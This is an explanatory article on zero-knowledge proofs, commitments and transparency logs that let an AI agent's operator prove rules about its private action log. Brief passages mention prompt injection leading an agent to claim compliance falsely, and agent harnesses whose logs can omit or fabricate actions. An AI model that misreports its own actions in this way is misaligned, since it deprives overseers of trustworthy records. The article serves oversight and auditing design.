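# Zero-knowledge proofs about the logged actions of AI agents

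## What it means to prove something about an agent's log

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that acts on other systems, for example by querying databases, sending messages, calling web services or making payments. The software that runs the agent usually keeps a log of those actions. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method that lets the holder of such a log convince an outsider that the log satisfies a stated rule, such as that no payment went over a limit, without revealing the log. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the method in 1985. Most of the work applying it to agents' logs dates from August 2025 or later and consists of preprints by small teams.

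A log is a list of entries, one per event. The typical event is a tool call, a request from the agent to outside software. Its entry holds the tool's name, the arguments the agent passed, the result, the time, and the identity of the agent or of the person it was working for. A payment entry might record a supplier's account number, the sum of $312.40, the bank's reply accepting the transfer, a timestamp and an agent identifier. Current logging also tends to cover model versions and errors, according to *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*.

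### Who asks for logs, and what disclosure costs

In the European Union, logs are needed partly for legal reasons. The AI Act requires logging for "high-risk" systems, a category that depends on how a system is used. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses such as hiring and credit scoring, while Annex I covers AI in products already subject to EU safety law. An agent that pays invoices is not high-risk for that reason alone. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must be technically capable of recording events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor the system in use. The article specifies fields only for remote biometric identification, where the log must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. Providers must keep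 any logs they control for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, and the European Commission's *Article 26* gives the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system.

None of these duties applies yet. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI, they start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. A system already on the market by its start date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. However, providers and deployers of high-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

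Even then, the Act will require less than the cryptographic literature sometimes implies. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (Gopalakrishna, 2026), which describes working proof software for agents, points out that the Act requires a system to be able to log but does not require anyone to make the log tamper-evident. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of system events record too little for high-risk work that people and AI share, because many serious failures come from confused delegation or from oversight that nobody exercised, and these leave little trace in a list of tool calls.

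The General Data Protection Regulation, by contrast, limits personal data to what is necessary for a given purpose and calls for technical measures to that end. On Gopalakrishna's reading, a risk officer who needs to know only whether an order was within a client's limit does not need the amount. He also notes that the EU's 2024 regulation on digital identity wallets names zero-knowledge proofs as a way to confirm a statement about a person without revealing the data behind it.

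An operator also has commercial reasons not to share a log. A purchasing agent's log contains customers' names and account numbers, and shows which suppliers the company uses and what it pays them. It may also list internal host names or access keys that would help an intruder. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) cites the case of the AI company DeepSeek, which left a database of more than a million log entries, including chat histories and secret keys, accessible without a password. Giving each auditor a copy of the log creates more places from which it can leak.

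Lawyers described this bind before agents existed. In *Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, Bamberger, Canetti and colleagues (2022) use the term "verification dilemma" for a choice between disclosing far more than the fact at issue and proving nothing. One of their cases is TargetSmart, a campaign data firm. According to its complaint, it gave its source code and client information to a prospective investor under a non-disclosure agreement, then learned that the investor represented its main competitor. The agreement gave TargetSmart grounds to sue but did not keep the code secret. Bamberger and colleagues found only two earlier legal works that discussed zero-knowledge proofs in substance, a 2017 article on accountable algorithms and a 2019 note on privileged documents in litigation. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) applies the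 same argument to auditing AI models, where inspecting a model's parameters may expose intellectual property or personal data.

A simpler alternative to a proof is to take somebody's word. Gopalakrishna gives good reasons not to take the agent's own word, such as "I checked, the payment is within policy." An attacker can make the agent falsely claim compliance by planting instructions in text it reads (prompt injection). Language models are also unreliable at exact numerical checks, and a chat message doesn't commit anyone to a precise claim or a particular version of a policy. An operator's written assurance does bind a company, but the customer still can't check it.

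### The definition

The prover is the agent's operator, or the operator's software, which holds the private log and produces the proof. The verifier, such as an auditor or a customer, checks the proof without seeing the log. Public authorities can often require operators to hand over records, so verifiers without that power probably have the most to gain from these proofs.

The formal definition starts from a relation R(x, w), a test that a computer can run quickly and whose result is true or false. The public input x is visible to both sides, and the witness w is data that only the prover holds. The prover claims to have a w for which R(x, w) is true. For a log, w consists of the entries, and x contains the rule and a commitment, which is a short value that fixes the log without revealing it. A proof system for R needs three properties.

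Completeness means that an honest prover with a valid witness convinces the verifier. In the notation of *Fairly Compensated Distributed Information Retrieval and Augmentation for AI Agents* (2026), the verifier accepts with probability at least 1 − negl(λ). Here λ is a security parameter, roughly the length of the keys, and negl(λ) is a quantity that shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in λ.

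Soundness means that a cheating prover has only a negligible probability of getting the verifier to accept a false statement. *The Aegis Protocol* (Adapala and Alugubelly, 2025) defines this as a game for agent policies. An adversary may request as many valid proofs of true statements as it has time for, and must then output a statement x\* and a proof. It wins if the verifier accepts the proof although no witness for x\* exists. The system is sound if every adversary with realistic computing power wins with negligible probability. Cryptographers call a system an "argument" if its soundness holds only against such adversaries, and most practical systems are arguments.

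For logs, ordinary soundness is slightly too weak. A commitment compresses millions of bytes into a few dozen, so many possible logs share any given commitment, and some of them will satisfy the rule even if the real log does not. The statement "a compliant log with this commitment exists" is therefore almost always true, and proving it gives the verifier no evidence about the real log. The verifier needs a stronger property called knowledge soundness, under which a prover can produce an acceptable proof only if it holds a valid witness, in this case a compliant log that matches the commitment. Since nobody can feasibly find a second log with the same commitment, the witness has to be the log the operator committed to.

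Zero knowledge protects the prover. It requires a simulator, an efficient program that receives only x and produces transcripts that no efficient observer can distinguish from real conversations between prover and verifier. Because a program without the witness can produce everything the verifier sees, the verifier learns nothing about the witness from the conversation. The guarantee does not cover x or the circumstances of the exchange. In Gopalakrishna's example of a trading agent, a burst of requests to check order limits reveals that somebody is trading, even though every amount stays hidden.

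### A proof in small numbers

Claus Schnorr's protocol for proving knowledge of a secret exponent illustrates all three properties, and Gopalakrishna works through an example with numbers small enough to check by hand. All arithmetic is on remainders after division by 23. Because 2¹¹ = 2,048 = 89 × 23 + 1, the powers of 2 repeat every eleven steps, so we count exponents modulo 11. Let the public input be x = 13 and the witness be w = 7. The relation R(x, w) holds when 2ʷ leaves the remainder x, which it does here because 2⁷ = 128 = 5 × 23 + 13.

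1. The prover picks a random number, say k = 3, and sends a = 2³ = 8.
2. The verifier replies with a random challenge, say e = 5.
3. The prover sends z = k + e·w = 3 + 35 = 38, which is 5 modulo 11.
4. The verifier checks that 2ᶻ equals a·xᵉ modulo 23. On the left, 2⁵ = 32 leaves 9. On the right, 13⁵ leaves 4, and 8 × 4 = 32 again leaves 9. The verifier accepts.

The protocol is complete because an honest prover always passes. To see why it is sound, suppose a prover could answer two different challenges after sending the same a = 8. The answer to e = 5 is 5, and the answer to e = 1 is 10. Dividing the difference of the answers by the difference of the challenges gives (5 − 10)/(5 − 1), which is 7 modulo 11, the secret. Anyone who can answer two challenges therefore effectively knows the secret, so a cheat who doesn't know it can prepare for at most one challenge. With eleven possible challenges,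 that cheat has a one in eleven chance of passing. Real systems use groups whose size is a number about 250 bits long, which makes the chance of a lucky guess negligible.

The protocol is zero-knowledge because anyone can forge a transcript by running the steps backwards, without knowing the number 7. The forger first chooses a challenge and an answer, such as e = 4 and z = 1, then computes the opening message that makes the check succeed, a = 2ᶻ·x⁻ᵉ = 18. The transcript (18, 4, 1) passes the test in step 4, since 18 × 13⁴ leaves 2. If the verifier draws its challenges at random, forged transcripts have exactly the same distribution as real ones. This forgery doesn't work in a live exchange, where the prover must commit to a before learning e.

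An audit rarely allows the prover and verifier to exchange messages live, so the prover usually uses the Fiat–Shamir transform. It computes the challenge itself as a hash (a scrambled digest) of the statement and its first message. Because it cannot control the hash, it must still fix its first message before it learns the challenge. The result is a single file that anyone can check later. Proofs about logs use far more complex relations than 2ʷ = x, but many keep this pattern of commitment, unpredictable challenge and response.

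### One log and three rules

A single example will serve from here on. An operator runs a purchasing agent and holds a log of 10,000 tool calls, each entry 1,024 bytes long, a little over 10 million bytes in all. A customer wants assurance on three rules:

- no payment exceeds $500;
- every payment follows an approval;
- every network request goes to a host on an agreed list.

For the payment limit, the public input x consists of the log's commitment, the $500 limit and the claimed answer, "satisfied". The witness w is the 10,000 entries together with any secret values used to make the commitment. R(x, w) is true when the entries match the commitment and every payment among them is at most 50,000 cents. One payment of $501 anywhere in the log makes the relation false, so by soundness the operator cannot produce a proof. The customer then receives no proof and cannot tell whether the log contains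 a violation, the software failed or the operator declined to answer.

The limit applies to each payment entry separately. The approval rule relates entries to one another and depends on their order, and the host rule compares entries with a list from outside the log. Each rule must also be stated more exactly than it is in English. The approval rule, for example, must specify whether one approval covers a single payment or every payment after it. In *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, Gabbay (2026) proposes that agents attach such proofs to their actions, but acknowledges that a certificate shows only that the formal specification holds, not whether it was the right specification to write.

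### Three different objects of proof

"Proving what an agent did" can refer to any of three statements, which differ greatly in how much work they take to prove and in what a customer can conclude from them.

A proof can establish a property of the committed log, such as that every payment in it is at most $500. This is a statement about recorded data, so the proof works the same way whether a language model, a clerk or a script caused the payments.

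A proof can instead show that a particular set of weights, given a particular prompt, produced the recorded output. This rules out the secret use of a cheaper or altered model. It doesn't show that the agent stayed within the spending limit, because a model that runs as designed can still order a $900 payment that exceeds it.

A proof can also show that a check on the log ran correctly. Suppose the customer's auditors have a program that reads the entries, converts currencies and prints "pass". A proof can show that this program printed "pass" when run on the committed log. For a rule as simple as the $500 limit, this amounts to proving the property itself, since the program is little more than the rule written out. A longer program may pass a log that lacks the property. If the auditors forgot that the agent can also pay through a second tool, the proof is valid but the agent may still have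 broken the limit.

*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) describes a way to test whether an agent really runs its declared model. The agent or a replay service runs that model again on the recorded input, and the proof covers only the character-by-character comparison of the two outputs. For outputs of about a thousand characters, this takes 19,238 arithmetic constraints, compared with roughly ten billion for a proof of the model's own computation. However, the second run happens outside the proof, so the verifier has to trust whoever performs it.

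Most of the proposals for agents concern the log or the data that goes into it. Gopalakrishna credits Adapala and Alugubelly with the first such proposal, in August 2025. Their agent would prove that an action complies with a policy before taking it, but they evaluated the design in a simulation, without an actual prover. In December 2025, Jing and Qi implemented proofs about the messages that agents exchange in *Zero-Knowledge Audit for Internet of Agents*, so that an auditor could check bills and compliance without reading the content. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) proposes tying the agent's identity, its request, the circumstances and the policy in one relation. Gopalakrishna's own system proves that a private number, such as the value of an order, lies within a limit, and his timings come from running code.

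## How a log is fixed so that a proof can refer to it

To prove that no payment in the purchasing agent's log exceeds $500, the operator first needs a commitment to all 10,000 entries. The operator makes it with a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns input of any length into a 32-byte digest. The same input always gives the same digest, and nobody knows a feasible way to find two different inputs that share a digest.

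### From entries to a log root

Hash functions work on bytes, so the operator and the verifier must agree on how to write each entry as bytes. `{"tool":"pay","cents":31240}` and `{"cents":31240,"tool":"pay"}` record the same payment but have different digests. A logging system therefore needs fixed rules for field order, spacing, text encoding and number format. Garden's *The First Zero-Knowledge Proof of AI Safety Judgment* describes a commercial agent-monitoring product from Mnemom that sorts field names alphabetically before it signs a record. Whole cents are safer than decimals because 312.4 and 312.40 are the same number written as different text. The prover must also read the amount from the same bytes that it hashes, since otherwise it could check one amount and commit to another.

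The operator then draws a random value of, say, 32 bytes for each entry. This value is the salt. Writing H for the hash function, ‖ for joining bytes end to end, and sᵢ for the salt of entry eᵢ, the entry's leaf hash is

Lᵢ = H(0x00 ‖ sᵢ ‖ eᵢ).

A hash chain combines the leaf hashes one after another. It starts from a fixed value h₀ and continues with

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ Lᵢ),

so the last value depends on every entry and on their order, and can serve as the log root. Gopalakrishna uses a simpler form for his audit log, hᵢ = SHA256(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ entryᵢ). In one of his tests, an edit to a single past entry broke the chain, and the software detected it.

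A Merkle tree combines the hashes in pairs instead. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling (2021), in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, specify such a tree for public logs of website certificates. For a log of four entries, numbered 0 to 3, the steps above the leaf hashes are:

- P = H(0x01 ‖ L₀ ‖ L₁)
- Q = H(0x01 ‖ L₂ ‖ L₃)
- root = H(0x01 ‖ P ‖ Q)

The root is at the top of the tree, with P and Q below it. L₀ and L₁ are below P, and L₂ and L₃ are below Q. To show somebody that entry 2 is in the log, the operator discloses e₂, its salt, its position and an inclusion proof, which is the pair of hashes [L₃, P]. The recipient computes L₂ from the entry, then Q from L₂ and L₃, then the root from P and Q, and compares the result with the root it already holds.

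The prefixes 0x00 and 0x01 distinguish entries from inner nodes. Without them, a cheat could present a two-entry log under the same root. Its first entry would have L₀ as its salt and L₁ as its text, so its leaf hash would be P. Logs whose length is not a power of two also need care. Laurie and colleagues split a list of n entries at the largest power of two below n, which gives each length exactly one tree shape. Garden's software duplicates the last node of any row with an odd number of nodes, so a three-entry log has the same root as the four-entry log that repeats its last entry. A verifier who knows the number of entries can tell the two apart, and Mnemom's certificates include that number.

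For the log of 10,000 entries, with 32-byte hashes, the two structures compare as follows.

| Task | Chain | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| Add an entry | a leaf hash and one more | a leaf hash and, on average, one more |
| Show that the first entry is in the log | 9,999 other leaf hashes, about 320,000 bytes | 14 hashes, 448 bytes |
| Show that the log extends an older one with 9,000 entries | 1,000 leaf hashes, 32,000 bytes | at most 15 hashes, 480 bytes |

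The chain is simpler to program, and proving a rule about every entry takes no more computation with it than with a tree. SHA-256 processes its input in blocks of 64 bytes. A leaf hash takes 17 blocks here and each further hash takes two, so a proof that reads the whole log covers about 190,000 blocks under either structure. A proof about the first entry alone would cover 45 blocks with a tree and about 20,000 with a chain. A tree is therefore the better choice for an operator who expects questions about single payments.

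### Why a bare hash does not hide an entry

The salt looks like an optional extra, and some designs leave it out. One is zk-MCP, the system by Jing and Qi. Its agents exchange messages in the format of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. After a session, an agent proves to an outside auditor how many messages of each type the session contained. With the proof, the auditor receives those counts and one hash per message,

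hashes[i] = Poseidon(json_num[i], total_len[i]),

where json_num is the message's bytes packed into numerical form, total_len is its length, and Poseidon is a hash function designed for use inside proofs. Nothing in this formula is random. Moreover, the circuit accepts only messages of the form `{"type": "X"}`, at most 64 bytes long, where X is one of eight known types.

An auditor can hash all eight possible messages and compare the results with the list. The auditor already knows from the counts how many messages of each type there were, and can now tell from the matches which type each message was. Since the messages contain nothing except a type, the auditor recovers the whole session.

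With only eight candidates for the content, the auditor can hash each one and see which matches the digest. Jing and Qi argue that the hashes protect the content because hash functions are one-way, but one-wayness only means that nobody can feasibly work back from a digest to an input drawn at random from an enormous set.

The design also fails the paper's own definition of privacy. In that definition, an attacker picks two messages, the prover makes a proof about one of them, and the attacker should do no better than chance at guessing which. Suppose the attacker picks two sessions that contain the same messages in a different order, so that the counts don't help tell them apart. The attacker can still hash the messages, compare the hashes with the published list, and identify the right session every time.

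Real log entries vary more than this, but often not enough to prevent guessing. Suppose a competitor knows every field of a payment entry except the sum. If the limit is $500, there are 50,000 possible sums in cents, and a laptop can hash all the possible entries almost instantly. A random reference number from the bank would make the entry harder to guess, but not for the bank or the supplier, who also know the number. In Garden's system, certificates contain SHA-256 hashes of the agent's reasoning and declared values, among other inputs. He writes that these hashes do not reveal the inputs, and mentions no salt. Nobody is likely to guess a long passage of reasoning word for word, but a short list of declared values might be guessable.

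A salt of 32 random bytes has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, so an attacker who has the right message in hand still can't confirm it. In zk-MCP, the repair would take one more private input per message:

hashes[i] = Poseidon(json_num[i], total_len[i], salt[i]).

The proof would tie the counts to the hashes as before. The agent could also open a single message later by disclosing it with its salt.

Each entry needs its own salt. The inclusion proof for entry 2 contains L₃, the leaf hash of entry 3, so if the whole log shared one salt, anyone who received it with entry 2 could test guesses about entry 3. Separate salts for 10,000 entries take up 320,000 bytes. An operator can avoid storing them by computing each salt from a secret key and the entry's number, but this makes personal data harder to erase. The hash of a deleted entry has to stay, or the root would no longer match. If the salt was drawn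 at random, the operator can destroy it along with the entry's text, and then nobody can test guesses against the remaining hash.

### Commitments that a verifier can add

A salted hash commits to any string of bytes, but a verifier can't calculate with it. The hashes of two payments do not lead to the hash of their sum. Pedersen commitments, which Gopalakrishna uses for order values, commit to numbers and allow addition. The commitment to a number v is

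C = vG + rH,

where r is a random number that plays the part of the salt. G and H are two fixed public elements of a group, usually points on an elliptic curve, whose size is a large prime q. The notation vG means G added to itself v times.

The commitment hides v completely. For every other value v′, exactly one r′ gives the same C, so even unlimited computing power could not identify the true v. The commitment also binds the operator to v, provided nobody knows the number k for which H = kG. If the operator could open C both as (v, r) and as (v′, r′), then vG + rH = v′G + r′H, and rearranging gives k = (v − v′)/(r′ − r). The operator would then have computed k, which nobody knows how to do in a group of this size.

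The arithmetic modulo 23 from the Schnorr example is small enough to break. Adding group elements there means multiplying remainders, so with G = 2 and H = 3 the commitment is C = 2ᵛ·3ʳ. For v = 4 and r = 2, this is 16 × 9 = 144, which leaves a remainder of 6. The values v = 5 and r = 6 give the same commitment. Anyone who notices that 3 = 2⁸, so k = 8, can find this second opening. In a real system, an operator who chose H could pick k first and then change committed amounts at will, so designers usually derive H by hashing a public string.

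If C₁ commits to v₁ with random number r₁, and C₂ commits to v₂ with random number r₂, then C₁ + C₂ commits to v₁ + v₂ with random number r₁ + r₂. Suppose an operator has published a commitment to each of three payments, of $312.40, $87.60 and $100. The operator then discloses the total of $500 and the sum of the three random numbers. A customer adds the three commitments and checks that the result matches the disclosed total and sum, without learning any single amount.

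Subtraction gives the spending limit. For the payment of 31,240 cents, the verifier computes

50,000·G − C = 18,760·G − rH,

which is a commitment to the unspent part of the limit. The verifier does this without learning either 31,240 or 18,760. It still has to know that the difference isn't negative, and in arithmetic modulo q a payment of $501 leaves q − 100, an enormous positive number. The operator therefore adds a range proof, which shows that a hidden number lies between zero and a stated bound.

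### Conflicting and backdated roots

A root fixes one log, but it doesn't stop the operator from keeping two. The operator could give its customer the root of a log that omits a $900 payment, and give its bank the root of a log that includes it. Both roots would pass every check described so far. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "equivocation" for inconsistent proofs of this kind given to different parties.

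An operator can also build the root after the fact. Suppose a customer asks in December for proof that every payment in November followed an approval. If nobody outside the company saw a root before December, the operator can add any missing approvals then, give them November timestamps and recompute the hashes and the root. A chain shows an edit only to someone who kept the old final hash. Garden points out that inserting a record means recomputing all later hashes, which invalidates their signatures, but the holder of the signing key can sign again. He acknowledges that a compromised operator could publish a different root, and leaves anchoring the root elsewhere to future work.

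The simplest remedy is to have an independent service sign each root, together with the time, soon after the root is computed. The signature shows that the entries beneath the root existed by that time. This limits backdating, but the operator can still obtain timestamps for two conflicting roots.

Publication in a shared record makes conflicts visible. Birkholz and colleagues define an architecture for such records, known as SCITT, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) gives its date as June 2026 and its status as Proposed Standard in *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)*. They wrote it for software supply chains, but an operator could use it for log roots in four steps:

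1. The operator signs a statement that contains the root. The architecture allows a statement to contain a hash in place of sensitive data.
2. A transparency service checks the signature and applies its own registration policy.
3. The service adds the statement to an append-only record and notes the time.
4. It returns a receipt, which is a signed inclusion proof that anyone who trusts the service's key can check offline.

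Everyone with access to the record must see the same sequence of statements, so two roots registered for the same month would both be visible, but the customer still has to check for them. The customer should also require the operator to use a particular service, since operators can register statements selectively or use different services for different audiences. Birkholz and colleagues advise against accepting statements that lack a receipt from a trusted service.

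The service itself might show different records to different people. Laurie and colleagues admit that a log can defeat their auditing this way, so users have to treat each log as a trusted third party. Later systems add outside parties who keep a record of what the log showed them. Specifications call these parties witnesses, but the private data w in a proof is also called a witness, so "log witness" is the safer term.

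*The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)* (Mih, 2026) applies the idea to private logs, including agents' records. It is an individual draft submitted to the IETF in August 2026, not a standard. The operator keeps its entries private and sends out only signed checkpoints, at intervals no longer than a maximum it has declared. Each checkpoint contains the log's current size and commitment, along with those of the previous checkpoint. A log witness compares the previous values with the last checkpoint it accepted, and verifies a short proof that the new log extends the old one. If either check fails, the witness must refuse to sign and treat the failure as evidence of tampering. The witness has to remember the last checkpoint because an operator could keep two conflicting histories that are each internally consistent.

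Under Mih's scheme, an operator can backdate an entry by at most the checkpoint interval plus the log witness's delay. With hourly checkpoints, a forged approval for a November payment must be logged within about an hour of its claimed time. Entries after the last witnessed checkpoint don't have this protection, and a log witness run by the operator provides none. Log witnesses also can't check whether the entries are true or whether the operator keeps a second log under another name.

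One log witness is not enough. A contributor to the mailing list of Sigsum, a transparency-log project, explained that a log witness's signature shows only that nobody has presented it with a conflicting view. Under the specification *tlog cosignature*, users therefore require signatures from a quorum. If a customer demands signatures from three of five log witnesses, two conflicting roots need six signatures between them, so at least one log witness must have signed both. OmniWitness, which is listed in the Go language's package index, pkg.go.dev, runs a log witness and the programs that supply it with checkpoints as a single executable.

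All this protects the customer only if the verifier checks that the root in the proof's public input is the witnessed one, rather than accepting whatever root arrives with the proof.

### SHA-256 or a proof-friendly hash

Checking the payment limit takes only 10,000 comparisons, while fixing the log requires hashing about 190,000 blocks with SHA-256. Hashing will probably be most of the prover's work, so the choice of hash function matters more than in ordinary logging.

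SHA-256 shifts and mixes individual bits, which is fast on a normal processor. Many proof systems, however, express everything as additions and multiplications modulo a large prime, so each bit operation has to be translated into those terms. Poseidon already uses additions and multiplications modulo the prime, so it needs far fewer equations per hash. However, cryptographers have had much less time to look for weaknesses in Poseidon, which was presented in 2021, about twenty years after SHA-256 appeared.

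Poseidon is also less standardized than SHA-256. Its output depends on the prime and several other parameters, so a log written for one proof system may be awkward to use with another. The operator also has to split entries into pieces smaller than the prime. With a prime of about 254 bits, each piece holds at most 31 bytes, so a 1,024-byte entry becomes 34 pieces. The byte format must specify how to split entries, or two programs may split the same entry differently and compute different roots.

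To switch an existing log from SHA-256 to Poseidon, the operator has to rehash every old entry, because it can't convert the old hashes. It can only do this if it kept the entries. The new root will also carry the date of the switch. To inherit the dates of the old checkpoints, the operator must prove once that both roots cover the same entries, and that proof includes all the SHA-256 work that the switch was supposed to avoid. Log witnesses that verify each extension of the log would also need to support Poseidon.

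The operator can handle future entries with less work. It leaves its SHA-256 log and log witnesses as they are, builds a Poseidon tree over each new batch of entries, and appends that tree's root to the old log as one more entry. The verifier uses an ordinary inclusion proof to check that the witnessed log contains the Poseidon root, and the zero-knowledge proof refers only to that root. The operator has to compute a second hash per entry and write some new code. This arrangement doesn't show that the Poseidon tree holds the same entries as the SHA-256 log, so a customer who needs that assurance still needs a proof that computes both hashes.

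## Whether the log matches what happened

Suppose the purchasing agent pays a supplier $900, but the payment is logged as $90. The operator commits to the log, collects log witnesses' signatures on the root, and proves that no payment in the log exceeds $500. The proof is valid because every logged sum is at most $500, even though the agent actually paid $900. Gopalakrishna describes this limit for a single number, where a proof binds a statement to the committed value but can't show that the value matches the system of record, which for a payment is the bank's ledger.

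The wrong sum is a failure of source integrity, the property that the committed entries match what happened in the systems they describe. If the operator instead leaves the $900 payment out, the remaining 9,999 entries can all be accurate, and the operator can still prove that none of them records a payment above $500. This is a failure of log coverage, the property that every action in scope left an entry in the log. According to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026), an international standard for financial auditing makes the same distinction between occurrence, meaning that recorded events happened, and completeness, meaning that the records include every event.

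### What the operator's own records cannot settle

Better cryptography over the same log doesn't help with coverage, and Zhao gives a short proof of this. In one possible history of November, the agent made only payments of up to $500. In another, it also made the $900 payment, but the operator never logged it. The log, its root and its witnessed checkpoints are identical in both histories, so anyone who reads only these has to reach the same verdict in both. "Satisfied" would be wrong in the second history and "violated" in the first, so the only safe verdict is "undecidable". Zhao applies the argument to signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints. It applies equally to a zero-knowledge proof, since the operator computes the proof from the same entries.

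Contradicting the claim takes much less evidence, because a single genuine entry for $900 is enough. This relies on Zhao's assumption that the operator may omit actions but never records one that didn't happen. The false $90 entry breaks that assumption, so real records can be less reliable than those in the model.

In most agent systems today, only the agent's own software writes the record. *Hearsay* (2026), a benchmark by Dai, Yang and colleagues, audited sixteen agent frameworks and found that in all of them the only writer was the harness, the software that drives the model and runs its tools. The researchers also altered records and gave them to human readers and to AI models from three vendors. Even the best reader noticed only half of the alterations. Zhao reports another result from this work: a hash chain that the harness kept over its own log flagged none of 28 injected omissions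 and fabrications, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28. The argument about two histories would predict this result. Every remedy therefore needs evidence from somebody else, and the customer has to decide whether to trust that party.

### A recorder outside the agent's control

The operator can take record-keeping away from the agent and give it to separate software. Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Proof of Execution*, describe such a design, in which an action goes through five steps:

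1. The planner, which contains the language model, proposes an action under a contract that lists what it may do.
2. A gateway checks the proposal against the policy and signs an "allow" or a "deny".
3. If the gateway allows the action, a component known as the effector sends a description of it to the recorder.
4. The recorder adds the event to a hash chain, signs it and acknowledges it.
5. Only then does the effector carry out the action.

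Coverage comes from the way the operator hands out credentials. If only the effector has the bank password, and it never pays without an acknowledgement, then every payment has an entry. A second copy of the password anywhere in the company breaks this guarantee. Rhodes and Kang include such failures in their security theorem. Under their assumptions, an attacker's chance of getting a bad execution past the checks is at most

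negl(λ) + ε_tc + ε_dep + ε_clock,

where ε_tc is the probability that an effect goes unrecorded, ε_dep that an action depended on an input nobody declared, and ε_clock that the recorder's clock ran backwards. Longer keys reduce only the first term. The other three depend on how well the company runs its systems.

Because the recorder signs before the bank acts, the log can also contain payments that the bank then refused. This doesn't weaken a proof about the $500 limit, but a proof about total spending would also need the bank's reply.

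In Proof of Execution, a validator reads the whole record and checks, among other things, that every effect has a matching "allow", that nothing happened after a "deny", and that the hash chain is intact. The method doesn't use zero-knowledge proofs, which Rhodes and Kang leave to future work.

They built a prototype, which ran on a single machine. Over 1,000 trials, it raised the time for one simple action from 4.1 to 6.8 milliseconds, and the time for a batch of 50 parallel actions from 61.2 to 63.9. The added time is small next to the seconds that a language model often takes to respond. A typical record of eight events took 1.1 kilobytes after compression. That excludes the documents and tool replies needed to replay the run, which could add ten to a hundred times as much.

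Rhodes and Kang also injected attacks, running 10,000 trials of each type. Some attacks skipped the gateway, while others replaced, reordered or deleted events. The validator rejected every altered record and no unaltered one. However, the attacks that skipped the gateway left an event in the record. A payment made with a leaked password would leave no event, and the reported tests do not cover that case.

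The customer has to trust whoever runs the gateway, the effector and the recorder. If the operator runs all three, the design protects the operator from its own agent, for example after a prompt injection, but does little for a customer who suspects the operator.

### Records from the other side of the transaction

The bank knows what it paid and usually has no reason to help the operator hide a large payment, so it could sign a receipt for each payment. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) specifies a protocol for such receipts, called Sello. The service that an agent calls signs a receipt containing the time, the result, and hashes of the request and reply. It then encrypts the receipt so only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it in a transparency log. The agent's access token contains the owner's encryption key, signed by the token issuer, so a compromised agent can't redirect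 the receipts to somebody else.

Creating a receipt took a median of 0.45 milliseconds on a laptop, and checking one took 0.28. Figuera measured this with a mock transparency log inside the same program, so the figures exclude network delays. Adoption is a bigger obstacle than speed. Figuera acknowledges that no service issues these receipts yet, and services have little incentive to start.

Receipts can support a zero-knowledge proof. The operator adds the bank's signatures to the witness, and the relation R then also requires that the bank signed the sum in each payment entry. Gopalakrishna prefers a simpler arrangement in which the proving software runs next to the source of the data and the source signs the commitment. If the source's owner won't host that software, the source can instead give the agent the value with a signature over the value and its random number.

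These signatures establish source integrity as long as the bank is honest. They don't establish coverage, because the operator can leave out both an entry and its receipt. Publishing the receipts in a transparency log helps only partly, since the log could return ten valid receipts when it holds twenty, as Figuera points out. An agent can also pay through a service that issues no receipts. To cover one account, the bank could sign the number of payments it made from that account in November. The operator would then prove that its own log contains that many different bank-signed payments.

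Alternatively, an auditor can compare the log with a second party's records. Zhao illustrates this with records made up for teaching, without running an agent. In the example, a firm says a person approves every external email. For emails with attachments, the auditor compares the agent's log with the mail gateway's deliveries and with the approvals on a separate authorization server. In one case, the agent's chat window recorded a user's confirmation, but the server held no approval. If the server's log is complete, the missing approval contradicts the firm's claim. In another case, the agent's signed and hash-chained log passed every check and contained three emails, but the gateway had delivered four. The auditor could not conclude that the agent sent the fourth, because a person might have used the same account.

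Reconciliation has to go in both directions. Looking up each log entry in the second party's records exposes invented entries, and looking up each of those records in the log exposes omissions. The customer must trust the second party to be accurate and independent. In Zhao's example, the mail gateway belongs to another team in the same firm, which may satisfy an internal auditor but probably not a suspicious customer.

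If the bank signs a monthly statement, the operator can use it instead of the agent's log to prove that payments stayed within the $500 limit, ideally with an account that only the agent uses. The operator still needs the log for the approval rule, because a bank statement doesn't show who approved what.

### Evidence from an encrypted web session

A bank that doesn't digitally sign anything for its customers probably still shows them their transactions over an encrypted TLS connection. A recording of that session can't prove to an outsider what the bank sent, because the operator and the bank share the session keys, so the operator could have forged the bank's replies.

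Web proofs, also known as zkTLS, solve this by adding a notary. The operator's software and the notary jointly run the operator's side of the connection. Neither can complete it alone, and only the operator sees the text. The notary then signs a commitment to the conversation. Later, the operator can disclose parts of it, such as the list of payments, while hiding its password. To hide the payment amounts too, the operator would add a zero-knowledge proof about the committed text. The bank doesn't need to change anything. The customer trusts the bank to answer truthfully and the notary not to collude with the operator.

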